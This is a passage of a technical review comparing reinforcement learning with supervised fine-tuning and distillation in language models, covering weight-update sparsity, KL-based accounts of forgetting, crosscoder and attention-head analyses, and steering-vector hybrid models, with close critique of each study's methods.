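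Much of this sparsity comes from the way computers store weights. Training commonly uses bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size is rounded away. A weight of 0.02 has to change by about 0.00008 before its stored value changes, but a typical RL step, with a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$, changes it by about 0.000003. It would take about 26 steps in the same direction to change the stored value. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights receive a gradient at each step, yet about 99% stay the same in bfloat16. RL needs small steps because larger ones destabilize it, which happened in their runs at learning rates above about $5 \times 10^{-6}$.

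Two experiments support this explanation. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, raised the learning rate, and most of the sparsity disappeared. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated their training in 32-bit precision and got identical performance with no sparsity. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) finds that the share of unchanged weights also falls as RL continues.

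At the settings people use, though, RL does leave more weights unchanged than SFT. Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by less than 0.00001, whatever its size. Zhu and colleagues used a threshold that scales with the weight and still found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after RL, against 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. In Huan and colleagues' own pair of models, the figures were 68.3% for RL and 18.8% for thinking-on SFT.

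Zhu and colleagues argue that RL is biased toward changing certain parts of a model, and that rounding only makes this bias visible. Five RL runs from one distilled model, with different data and algorithms, changed overlapping sets of weights. In one layer, about 58% of the weights that at least one of two runs changed were changed by both, compared with about 43% expected by chance. Some extra overlap would occur even without such a bias, because all five runs started with the same small weights, and small weights need the smallest changes to survive rounding. The paper's finding that RL rotates the dominant directions of the weight matrices less than SFT does is better evidence of the bias, since it doesn't depend on counting unchanged weights.

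Mukherjee and colleagues found that SFT of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own correct answers left 91% of its weights unchanged, while DPO on text unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. This is their most useful result for comparing distillation with RL, because it suggests that sparse changes go with familiar text, whether or not the algorithm uses a reward.

### RL's Razor

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting under both methods. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with many settings for each method, and compared the best trade-offs between performance on the new task and on six older benchmarks. RL improved performance on the new task with almost no loss elsewhere. SFT reached similar scores only with a loss of older abilities. This loss was sharpest when the new task was mathematics, for which the SFT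 traces came from DeepSeek-R1.

Testing explanations of forgetting takes hundreds of runs, so *RL's Razor* uses a small substitute task called ParityMNIST. A network is given a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity, so for a picture of a 4, every even digit is correct. Many different sets of answers can therefore score 100%, just as a mathematics problem can have several valid solutions. The network was pretrained on this task and on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, then trained further on parity alone to measure how much it forgot about clothing. RL rewarded any digit of the right parity. One SFT version trained the network to answer 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one, and another used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones.

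These solutions are equally accurate but differ in how far they are from the starting network. Suppose that for a picture of a 4, the network gives each even digit a probability of 0.16 and each odd digit 0.04. A distribution with 0.2 on each even digit has a KL divergence of 0.22 from the original. Splitting the probability evenly between 0 and 4 gives 1.14, and always answering 0 gives 1.83.

The first of these is the closest possible. If $S$ is the set of correct answers and $p$ is the original distribution, every distribution $q$ that is always correct satisfies

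$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid S)\bigr) - \log p(S)$$

The last term is the same for every such $q$, so the minimum is at $q = p(\cdot \mid S)$, the model's own distribution with the wrong answers removed. With a reward of 1 or 0, each policy-gradient step pulls the model towards this filtered version of its current distribution. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that under idealized conditions RL ends at the always-correct policy closest to where it began, a preference they call RL's Razor. Neural networks don't generally meet those conditions, so the proof explains why RL tends to stay close to its starting point but doesn't guarantee that a real run will.

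Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting on the clothing task against $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$, the divergence from the original model $\pi_0$ to the trained model $\pi$, measured only on the new task. The results for every training method followed a single curve, which explained 96% of the variance in forgetting. The divergence in the opposite order explained 93%, measures of weight change 34% to 58%, and measures of activation change 52% to 55%. For the language models, the curve explained 71%. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say why a large shift on the new task disrupts old abilities.

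They then tested whether SFT with the right targets could avoid forgetting. In ParityMNIST they could compute the closest always-correct distribution exactly, and they drew SFT labels from it. This "oracle" SFT forgot less than RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL's trade-off between accuracy and forgetting.

A further experiment on the chemistry task separated two features of RL, training on the model's own samples and making wrong answers less likely. An on-policy method that learned only from correct answers behaved like GRPO, while an off-policy method that also learned from wrong answers behaved like SFT.

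The distribution of the training text may therefore matter more than the algorithm. This fits the weight-change results and Kim and colleagues' finding that imitating an RL model's answers recovered nearly all of its accuracy gain. If a distilled model has moved further from the base than an RL model has, the teacher's text is a plausible cause. The RL-trace SFT arm in the six-arm design would test this.

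The effect of distillation also depends on the student. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that training on traces from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in Gemma-3-12B-IT than in Qwen3-14B-Base, and attributes this to how well the teacher and student match. The distilled Qwen model even beat the RL models on GPQA Diamond. But the Gemma model had already been instruction-tuned, so it also had more to forget.

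### Forward and reverse KL

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in four Llama and Qwen instruct models. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, using SFT on a 70B model's answers raised its MMLU score by 11.1 points but lowered its performance on other tasks by 38.5 points. Training it with GRPO raised the MMLU score by 14.6 points with no loss on the other tasks.

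Like Javaheri and colleagues, they explain their results through the two directions of KL divergence, here between the trained model $\pi_\theta$ and an ideal target $\pi^*$. (In *RL's Razor*, the comparison is with the original model instead.) SFT minimizes the forward divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^* \| \pi_\theta)$, and RL with a KL penalty minimizes the reverse, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \| \pi^*)$. Their target for RL depends on the original model $\pi_0$ as well as the reward:

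$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

With their coefficient of $\beta = 0.05$, the target distribution gives a correct answer $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times the weight of a wrong answer that was equally likely under the original model. The target is practically the original model's distribution with the wrong answers removed, the same as Shenfeld and colleagues' oracle.

A simulation by Chen and colleagues shows that whether forward or reverse KL forgets more can depend on whether the model starts with one bell curve or two. Their target distribution has an old peak, representing prior knowledge, and a new one, representing the task. With a single bell curve, by the time the model has learned the new peak, it has lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old one under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. This fits the usual intuition. Researchers often call forward KL mode-covering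 and reverse KL mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak in the distribution, which suggests that RL should forget more because a mode-seeking model could abandon its old peak for a new one, while a mode-covering model would stretch over both. But if the model starts with two bell curves, it loses 0.12 under forward KL, while reverse KL moves the second curve to the new peak and barely changes the first.

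The intuition therefore depends on the model having only one peak to move. It also doesn't account for what the training data contains. In the simulation, as in most fine-tuning, the samples for forward KL came only from the new task, so the loss included no penalty for losing the old peak. Reverse KL, which represents RL here, also began to cause forgetting when the new peak was further from the model's nearest curve.

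One of their results suggests that training on familiar text is not enough to keep a model close to its base. In their Self-SFT condition, the model trained on its own correct answers, sampled once before training began. These answers come from the distribution closest to the original model among those that are always correct, so SFT on them should do little damage. But after Self-SFT on MMLU, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct lost 34.6 points on other tasks, more than the 28.9 it lost when it imitated the 70B model. Its KL divergence from the original model was 39.3, compared with 4.1 after GRPO.

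A likely reason is that it fitted the particular samples rather than the distribution they came from. It trained on at most five answers per question, used each twice, and had a high learning rate of $10^{-4}$. In tests on two Qwen models, sampling new answers at the start of each epoch removed most of the forgetting. SFT on answers collected throughout a GRPO run also caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO.

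Across all their runs, Chen and colleagues measured a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting. Pooling the tasks probably weakens the correlation, because typical divergences are many times larger on one task than on another. But the Self-SFT model above forgot more than the SFT model despite a smaller divergence (39.3 against 48.4), so KL divergence is an imperfect predictor even within one task.

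### Does SFT have to forget?

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) reran the Llama-3.1-8B comparison on MMLU with a lower learning rate and found that SFT could match GRPO's gain with essentially no loss elsewhere. On a tool-use task with Qwen2.5-7B, a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered the new-task score by about one point but preserved about nine points on older tasks, so researchers who choose settings by new-task accuracy alone would pick the version that forgets more.

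They also compared SFT with a form of on-policy distillation in which the teacher is a copy of the model that has seen the worked answer. Both methods caused severe forgetting at high learning rates, though the on-policy method tolerated a wider range of rates. With settings chosen for both gain and retention, the two did about equally well on chemistry and tool use. On bar-exam questions, SFT gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 to forgetting, while the on-policy method gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. On-policy data seems to help, but forgetting isn't inevitable when a model trains on text it didn't write.

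This objection is weaker against *RL's Razor*, which compared the best trade-offs from a range of settings, although its learning rates for SFT on language models never went below $10^{-5}$. The objection applies more directly to studies that train one SFT model and one RL model. It is unclear whether gentle SFT would be enough for reasoning distillation, where a base model has to learn to write thousands of tokens before answering.

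Joshi and colleagues also found that the size of the weight changes did not distinguish runs with severe forgetting from the others, which agrees with *RL's Razor*. Most of the losses were on tests where the model had to write out an answer, while scores on fixed-option tests stayed fairly stable. This supports the suspicion that some of the forgetting in Huan and colleagues' SFT models was trouble producing a usable answer.

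### A study of circuits

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, look for an explanation inside the network. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with either SFT or RL, then searched the original and trained models for the circuit that determines their answers to chemistry questions. A circuit here is a set of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The original model's circuit had 297 heads, about half of the model's heads. The SFT model's circuit kept 52% of those 297 heads, and the RL model's about 68%.

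The SFT circuit contains 46% of all the heads in the network and the RL circuit contains 51%, so random sets of heads of the same sizes would include about 46% and 51% of the original circuit. The SFT model's overlap is barely above 46%, and about five points of the 16-point gap in overlap between the two models could come from the RL circuit being larger.

Another limitation is that the team started RL from the SFT model, so the study compares SFT with SFT followed by RL and can't show how many heads would survive RL applied directly to the original model. The RL model shares more heads with the original than the SFT model does. If the search is reliable, the later RL must have restored heads that SFT had displaced. That would fit *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025), which reports that RL after SFT recovers abilities that SFT had damaged.

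The RL model retained more of its older abilities than the SFT model, even though its KL divergence from the original model was larger. Rojas Nunez and colleagues take this as a sign that output divergence may not predict forgetting. But they measured divergence on the older tasks, while *RL's Razor* relates forgetting to divergence on the new task. They identified circuits using the new task, so a preserved circuit is only indirect evidence about the mechanisms behind older abilities. A more direct test would be to look for circuits on the older tasks and run RL from the original model.

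## Do the two methods change internal features and attention heads differently?

Two studies directly compare the internals of SFT and RL models, one through features and the other through attention heads, and report a similar contrast. SFT quickly adds many new components, most of which stay, while RL adds fewer, and the ones that stand out keep changing during training. The difference in amount is believable because SFT usually moves a model further from its base. The evidence that particular features or heads are responsible for reasoning or generalization is much weaker.

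### Comparing features with crosscoders

*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* compares features in the SFT and RL models that its team trained on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. The team used crosscoders, which Anthropic's interpretability researchers introduced in a 2024 note on their Transformer Circuits Thread. For each token $x$, a crosscoder takes the activation $a^{(m)}$ from the middle layer of each model $m$, encodes all of them into one list of feature strengths $f$, and reconstructs each model's activation from that list:

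$$f = \text{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_m W_e^{(m)} a^{(m)} + b\Bigr), \qquad \hat a^{(m)} = W_d^{(m)} f + b^{(m)}$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimizes

$$\sum_m \|a^{(m)} - \hat a^{(m)}\|^2 + \beta \sum_k f_k \sum_m \|d_k^{(m)}\|$$

where $d_k^{(m)}$ is the decoder vector that feature $k$ uses to write to model $m$. The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second, an L1 penalty, makes every active feature costly, so the crosscoder uses few at a time.

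The team used the lengths of these decoder vectors to score how specific each feature is to the tuned model:

$$\frac{\|d_k^{\text{tuned}}\|}{\|d_k^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_k^{\text{tuned}}\|}$$

This ratio is 0.5 for a feature that both models use equally, 1 for one that only the tuned model uses, and 0 for one that only the base uses. For example, a feature with a decoder length of 4 in the tuned model and 1 in the base has a ratio of 0.8.

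Separate crosscoders, each comparing one tuned model with the base, learn different dictionaries, so feature 2,026 in one need not correspond to feature 2,026 in the other. A feature that both kinds of training add would be hard to recognize, so the team also trained a crosscoder on the base, SFT and RL models together. For each feature, it gives each model a score equal to that model's share of the feature's total decoder length. A feature common to all three models scores about one third for each.

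### Many SFT features, few RL features

Most features had a ratio near 0.5 in both arms. In the SFT arm, a substantial number were above 0.8, some of them close to 1, and others were close to 0. The team takes those near 0 as a sign that SFT removed part of what the base model had. The RL arm had very few features at either extreme. The pattern held for both Qwen bases, in the three-model crosscoder and in a repeat with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

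To see when the features appeared, the team saved five checkpoints from each run, trained a crosscoder on each checkpoint and the base model, and listed the 50 features most specific to the tuned model. The SFT lists overlapped heavily from the first checkpoint onwards, while lists from consecutive RL checkpoints shared almost no features until near the end of training.

The SFT features may have appeared early only because SFT used a higher learning rate, $5 \times 10^{-5}$ compared with $10^{-6}$ for RL. If each update moves a weight by at most about the learning rate, SFT could have moved a weight by up to about 0.0037 by the first checkpoint, a fifth of the way through its training, while RL could have moved one by up to about 0.0007 over its whole run.

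The turnover in the RL lists is harder to interpret. It comes from comparing five separately trained crosscoders, a kind of comparison the team warns against when introducing the three-model version, and the paper describes no step for matching their features. Starting every crosscoder from the same random weights might keep the feature numbering roughly aligned. Even then, if nearly all the RL features have ratios close to 0.5, the top 50 differ only slightly from the rest, and small differences between crosscoders would be enough to reorder them. Training two crosscoders on the same RL checkpoint would show how much turnover occurs when the model hasn't changed.

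*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) avoids the matching problem by applying one sparse autoencoder to every checkpoint of a run. It finds that the features RL strengthens depend on the difficulty of the training questions. Easy problems mainly strengthened features for direct answers and basic computation, and suppressed features for deliberation. Medium-difficulty problems strengthened features for both computation and multi-step reasoning. A list of "RL features" from a single run therefore partly reflects the questions used in that run.

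### How crosscoders can mislead

The decoder ratio can mark a feature as new when the base model already had it. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) traces this error to the L1 penalty and describes two ways it happens.

In the first, which they call complete shrinkage, a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base. Suppose that on some token its strength is 3 in the tuned model and 0.9 in the base. If one feature represents the concept, the loss is lowest when each reconstructed strength equals the true one minus $\beta/2$, or zero if that would be negative. With $\beta = 2$, the value in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, the reconstructed strengths are 2 and 0. The ratio is then 1, as if the base model lacked the concept. (How often this happens depends on the scale of the activations.)

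In the second, latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits a shared concept into one feature for each model. A shared feature of strength $f$ adds $f(\|d^{\text{base}}\| + \|d^{\text{tuned}}\|)$ to the loss. Two separate features that are active together add the same amount, so the loss is no lower with the shared one. If the models use the concept in partly different contexts, splitting it can mean the crosscoder needs one fewer feature.

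Minder and colleagues tested how common these errors are with the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. For each feature that looked exclusive to the chat model, they calculated how much of it to add to best explain the base model's activations, did the same for the chat model, and divided the first amount by the second. A result near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a result near 1 means both models have it. They did this separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructed and the part it missed, to distinguish decoupling from shrinkage. Most of the 3,176 apparently chat-only features failed the test. They also found 109 pairs in which a chat-only feature and a base-only feature pointed in nearly the same direction.

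Minder and colleagues saw similar effects in models fine-tuned with RL for reasoning and medical knowledge. They addressed the problem with a crosscoder that uses a BatchTopK rule, which keeps only the strongest features in each batch and puts no penalty on decoder length. With this version, features with higher ratios accounted for more of the difference between the base and chat models' outputs. To test this, they added features to the base model's activations, passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers and measured how close the output came to the chat model's. Over nine tokens near the start of each response, the half of the features with the highest ratios closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, features with high ratios did no better than those with low ones.

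*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* uses an L1 crosscoder and doesn't report this check. Some of its SFT-specific features may therefore be features the base model already had, which SFT strengthened or moved to new contexts. The base-only features, which SFT supposedly abandoned, could be the base model's copies of those same features. An easy test would be to look for base-only and SFT-only features that point in the same direction.

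Crosscoders can also miss real differences. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues attribute this to limited space in the dictionary. A shared feature reduces the reconstruction error of both models, so when space is short, training favours it over a feature that helps with only one. An exclusive feature is therefore learned only if it is useful very often. In their preliminary results on Claude models, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to seemingly unrelated contexts. BatchTopK doesn't remove the problem. In an example from Minder and colleagues, training selects a shared feature that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model over an exclusive one that lowers it by 1.0 in a single model.

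*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) measured this bias on artificial activations built from 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of two models. Every type of crosscoder tested learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones. The paper's own version, the dedicated feature crosscoder, reserves part of the dictionary for each model, and those features can't write to the other model. It found more of the exclusive concepts, especially when the dictionary was small, but usually also produced more false positives.

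Together, the two errors could make the gap between SFT and RL look larger than it is. The L1 penalty can make a large change in an old feature's strength look like a new feature, which would mostly affect SFT, while competition for space could hide the small changes that RL makes. The training text may also widen the apparent gap, because half of the crosscoders' 400 million training tokens came from DeepSeek-R1 reasoning traces. That text is probably closer to what the SFT model learned to write than to the RL model's output, so features that matter only in the RL model's own style of answer might rarely be active in it.

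This makes the number of specific features a poor measure of how many new concepts each method taught. The difference between the arms remains, though, since both went through the same procedure.

### Do a few features explain why RL generalizes?

The paper's boldest claim is that a small set of features causes the RL model's gains outside mathematics. To find them, the team selected the questions from five multiple-choice benchmarks that the RL model answered correctly and the base model didn't. They compared the two models' feature strengths at the last token. For each benchmark, they listed the features whose average increase was at least 20% of the largest average increase. The overlap between lists was more than 80% at its highest. Fifty features appeared in all five lists for Qwen3-4B-Base, and 16 did for Qwen2.5-7B.

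The team then set these features to zero in the RL model and, in a separate test, raised them to a fixed high value in the base model. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The first two columns show scores on the full benchmarks, and the last two show changes, in percentage points, on the selected questions only.

| Benchmark | Base | RL | Zeroing features in the RL model | Raising features in the base model |
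|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 28.4% | 32.8% | −21.9 | +12.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.6% | 76.1% | −24.4 | +24.4 |
| HeadQA | 33.7% | 36.1% | −23.8 | +14.3 |
| SciQ | 86.9% | 90.7% | −44.4 | +55.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 41.9% | 42.5% | −20.0 | +40.0 |

The choice of questions determines the direction of these results in advance, because the RL model scores 100% on them and the base model scores 0%. An intervention can therefore only lower the RL model's score or raise the base model's. The RL model's score would fall even if zeroing the features merely disrupted the model, and the base model's score would rise by 25 points even if raising the features only made it guess at random among four options.

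CommonsenseQA shows that this measure has little to do with generalization. On the full benchmark, the RL version of the 7B model did slightly worse than its base. Yet on the questions that only the RL model got right, the interventions had the same kind of effect as elsewhere.

The team also sensibly tested the features on two benchmarks not used to choose them, LogiQA and PIQA, but again included only questions that the RL model got right and the base model got wrong. PIQA has two options per question, so any change to the base model's wrong answer corrects it. The gains of 28 and 33 points on PIQA therefore show only that the intervention changed about three answers in ten.

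Neither the main text nor the appendices include the obvious control, which is to repeat both interventions with randomly chosen features that are active about as often and as strongly. The SciQ result for the 7B model is well above chance, so the features may do something more specific than disrupt the model. But the paper doesn't report how many questions it selected for each benchmark, and there may have been few. The OpenBookQA figures, for example, would fit 7 and 4 questions out of 32. A better test would score both interventions on the full benchmarks, where they could also lower performance.

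Even if the features do cause the gains, they may control something simpler than generalization. About three fifths of the 4B model's total gain across the five benchmarks came from CommonsenseQA, where its score rose from 20.1% to 50.5%. Each question has five options, so the base model was at chance, while the Qwen2.5-7B base scored 77.6%. It seems more likely that the 4B base had trouble with the answer format than that it lacked common sense. Features that were stronger at the last token across five multiple-choice benchmarks could well be involved in picking an option.

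### One feature for calling tools

*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) compares Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained with RL to call external tools. The RL model named a suitable tool in answer to 19% of 100 test prompts, and the base model never did. The paper uses a dedicated feature crosscoder, which reserves some of its features for the RL model. Amplifying just one of those features to 32 times its usual strength raised the RL model's success rate on 40 prompts by 65 percentage points (95% confidence interval 48 to 82).

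The feature responds to the formatting markers around tool calls, so it may act more like a switch that makes the model write a tool call than like knowledge of how to use tools. Shportko and colleagues caution that they measured the tendency to write correct calls under a fixed prompt and didn't look for a prompt that would bring out the base model's best tool use.

The RL model's low starting score was also easy to improve. Replacing its activations with a crosscoder's reconstruction of them, without amplifying anything, raised the success rate to an average of 50% across 48 crosscoders, and to 57% with the crosscoder used for the steering experiment. The team presumably measured the 65-point gain from the unmodified model's score, since adding 65 points to 57% would exceed 100%. If the unmodified score was again about 19%, steering raised it to about 84%, about 27 points higher than reconstruction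 alone.

Features outside the reserved part of the dictionary can also produce the ability. Amplifying 38 shared features raised the success rate by 62.5 points, and amplifying 33 features of an ordinary crosscoder raised it by 70. The reserved part seems to concentrate the effect in fewer features, which makes the behaviour easier to control. Features reserved for the base model had no effect, but they can't write to the RL model, so they don't serve as a random control. These gains are the best results from many combinations of features and strengths, and the team hasn't repeated them on new prompts.

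This study didn't include an SFT model for comparison. A model that learned the same format by imitating correct tool calls might well have a similar feature, so the result doesn't show that RL in particular concentrates an ability in this way.

### Attention heads during training

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, look at attention heads instead of learned features. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on OpenR1-Math-220k, a public set of mathematics problems with worked solutions, once with SFT and once with GRPO. After every 100 steps, they extracted the circuit that was active on AIME problems. Their method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, works roughly as follows:

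1. Treat the model as a graph. The nodes are its attention heads and feed-forward blocks, along with the input and output, and each edge carries one node's output to a later node.
2. Prepare two versions of a prompt that lead to different continuations, a "clean" one and a "corrupted" one. Run the model on both and record what each node writes.
3. For each edge, estimate how much the model's output would change if that edge alone carried the corrupted signal.
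4. Keep the edges with the largest estimated effects (the top 5,000 here), then remove weak edges and isolated nodes. The heads that remain form the circuit.

Actually swapping the signal on every edge would take far too many runs, so the third step uses gradients:

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z_u - z_u') \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial\, \text{input}_v}\bigg|_{z' + \frac{k}{m}(z - z')}$$

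Here $z_u$ and $z_u'$ are the outputs of node $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from those on the clean prompt. The gradient measures how sensitive $\mathcal{L}$ is to the input of node $v$. Averaging it over $m$ points between the two prompts makes the estimate more reliable than using the gradient at only one end.

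Park and colleagues call a head "emergent" if it is in the trained model's circuit but not in the starting model's. Under SFT, about half of the emergent heads had appeared by step 100, and most remained until the end, largely in the middle and late layers. Under GRPO, heads entered and left the circuit throughout training, and their number rose and fell with the accuracy reward. The paper lists 34 emergent heads for SFT and 19 for GRPO, compared with 56 heads in the starting model's circuit. DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model has 32 emergent heads, close to the SFT figure.

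Park and colleagues interpret the GRPO result as a search, in which training activates heads, tests them and prunes those that don't raise the reward. But every head exists from the beginning, and GRPO only adjusts weights. A head "emerges" when its edges rank high enough to pass the cut-off, so a head with edges near the cut-off could appear and disappear repeatedly while its function barely changes. The paper plots the number of heads and the reward but gives no statistic for how closely the curves agree.

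The prompts make the comparison with the starting model even harder. For the trained model, the clean prompt begins an answer in the style of a reasoning trace, with words such as "Okay, so I have this problem", and the corrupted prompt begins one in the starting model's more formal style. For the starting model, the two styles are swapped. The method may therefore find heads that continue a particular style of answer, whether or not they help with the mathematics, and it may count some heads as emergent because the clean text differs between the two models.

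As in the feature study, the arms differ in more than the method. SFT used a learning rate 40 times as high and five passes through the data instead of three. The SFT models also got worse overall, with more newly missed problems than newly solved ones. The appendix names the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as the starting model. If that is correct, the comparison with DeepSeek's distilled model lacks a shared starting point, because DeepSeek built that model on the base version.

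The contrast was less clear in a repeat of the experiment with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. GRPO still added and dropped heads, but after step 500 the circuit gained many more, spread over the early and middle layers, and the pattern looked more like SFT's. Park and colleagues suggest that a weaker starting model needs broader changes. If so, the difference between a compact RL circuit and a spread-out SFT circuit depends on what the starting model can already do.

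### What happens without the "reasoning" heads?

If the emergent heads are responsible for reasoning, removing them should hurt performance on mathematics more than removing other heads does. Park and colleagues zeroed the outputs of five to ten heads at a time in DeepSeek's distilled models. They compared the effect of removing the emergent "reasoning" heads with the effects of removing heads found only in the starting model's circuit and heads from a circuit for TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge.

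| Model and heads removed | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, none | 30.0% | 26.6% | 18.6% | 66.2% |
| 1.5B, reasoning heads | 26.6% | 16.6% | 17.1% | 59.0% |
| 1.5B, starting-model heads | 30.0% | 23.3% | 12.1% | 53.0% |
| 1.5B, trivia heads | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 7B, none | 40.0% | 43.3% | 35.3% | 81.9% |
| 7B, reasoning heads | 53.3% | 46.6% | 35.8% | 78.3% |
| 7B, starting-model heads | 53.3% | 43.3% | 37.3% | 83.1% |
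| 7B, trivia heads | 50.0% | 50.0% | 34.3% | 79.5% |

The paper cites the 1.5B model's drop from 30.0% to 26.6% on AIME 2024 as evidence that the reasoning heads matter, but that drop is one problem out of 30. The drop on AIME 2025 is three problems. On AMC, an easier competition, and on GPQA, removing the starting-model heads lowered scores more than removing the reasoning heads.

In the 7B model, removing either the reasoning heads or the starting-model heads raised the AIME 2024 score by four problems, and removing the trivia heads raised it by three. With so few problems, the most likely explanation is that none of these removals had much effect and the original score was low by chance.

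A collapse after removing heads is poor evidence of what those heads specialize in, because some heads are so important to the model's general operation that nothing works without them. For example, the 1.5B model scored zero on everything without the trivia heads, but that doesn't mean those heads specialize in reasoning.

This also affects the most striking result for SFT, that removing about five of the heads that emerged under SFT brought scores on AIME, AMC and MATH to nearly zero. The comparison scores, with no heads removed, are those of the starting model, so the team seems to have removed the heads from that model, before SFT. If so, these heads were already essential before the training that supposedly brought them into use, and the circuit identified for the starting model should have included them.

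Changing the strength of heads did not clarify their role either. Halving the output of heads that emerged during GRPO training on GSM8K problems raised the starting model's MATH score from 56.0% to 63.0%, and increasing it by 30% also raised the score, to 60.2%. Both changes lowered the AIME 2024 score from 13.3% to 3.3%. If these heads consistently helped or hurt performance on either benchmark, strengthening and weakening them should have had opposite effects.

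Setting a head's output to zero removes both what the head contributes to the current problem and its average output, which later layers may depend on. Replacing the output with its average over other prompts is gentler. Park and colleagues tried this in a small pilot on the distilled 1.5B model, with five reasoning heads and five starting-model heads. Replacing the outputs of either group lowered the AMC score from about 60% to about 50%. They concluded that this test separated the groups too weakly to be useful and went back to zeroing, but the result may mean that the two groups matter about equally.

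## Does reinforcement learning reuse reasoning behaviours the base model already has?

Researchers can look for what training added by removing heads from the trained model, or by adding something small to the base model and measuring how much of the trained model's performance this recovers. If a small addition is enough, the base model probably already had most of the abilities it needed. By this test, RL applied directly to Qwen2.5 models mostly reuses abilities they already had. The results for distilled models are very different, but much of the difference may come from the prompts and the steering method rather than from distillation.

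### Building a hybrid model

The fullest attempt is *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. Its approach is constructive model diffing, which tests an explanation of what training changed by building that change into the base model. An early version of the paper covered four distilled models and QwQ-32B. For the version published at the ICML conference in 2026, the team changed the method and added four Open-Reasoner-Zero models. The newer method works as follows:

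1. **Group the reasoning steps.** The team averages a trained model's activations over each sentence of its reasoning traces and trains a sparse autoencoder on the averages. The dictionary has only 5 to 15 features, so each feature has to stand for a broad kind of sentence. A language model reads examples of each kind and names it, for instance "Problem Decomposition" or "Answer Declarations".
2. **Find the disagreements.** The base model reads the trained model's solutions to about 9,800 questions. The team marks each token that differs from the base model's top choice, and the autoencoder assigns that position a category.
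3. **Train the steering vectors.** Each category $c$ gets one vector $V_c$, and a small network $\alpha$ sets how strongly to apply it. At a marked position $p$, the base model's activation $h_p$ becomes

$$h_p' = h_p + \alpha(h_p, c)\,V_c$$

Training adjusts the vectors and the small network to make the trained model's next token more likely. The base model's weights stay fixed.
4. **The trained model determines when to steer.** The base model writes the answer while the trained model processes the same text. Where their next-token predictions differ, the trained model's activations determine the category, and the matching vector steers the base model.

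The resulting hybrid gets its score from the base model's calculations and the trained model's timing. The team measures the share of the performance gap that it closes:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{trained} - \text{base}}$$

A high value suggests that the base model could already carry out each kind of step and that training mainly taught it when to do so. The hybrid also involves training its small network, which has about 2.6 million weights for a 32B model. But this network only sets the strength of a few fixed directions, which leaves little room to store solutions to particular problems.

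### Two trained models from one base

On average, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for the four Open-Reasoner-Zero pairs, compared with about 11% for the distilled pairs. (The distilled average is 8.5% if it includes the study's third benchmark, another 1,000 MATH questions.) The RL pairs also needed less steering. On GSM8K and MATH-500, the team steered 5% to 12% of tokens for the RL pairs and 12% to 23% for the distilled pairs.

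These averages mix the training method with the base model. All four RL models come from general Qwen2.5 bases, while the distilled models include one built on Llama-3.1-8B and one on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Even the two 1.5B pairs don't match, because the RL model of that size started from the general Qwen2.5-1.5B. Only Qwen2.5-32B appears on both sides. Its GSM8K results are:

| Trained model | Base | Hybrid | Trained | Gap recovered | Tokens steered |
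|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 32% | 23.3% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 94% | 11.5% |

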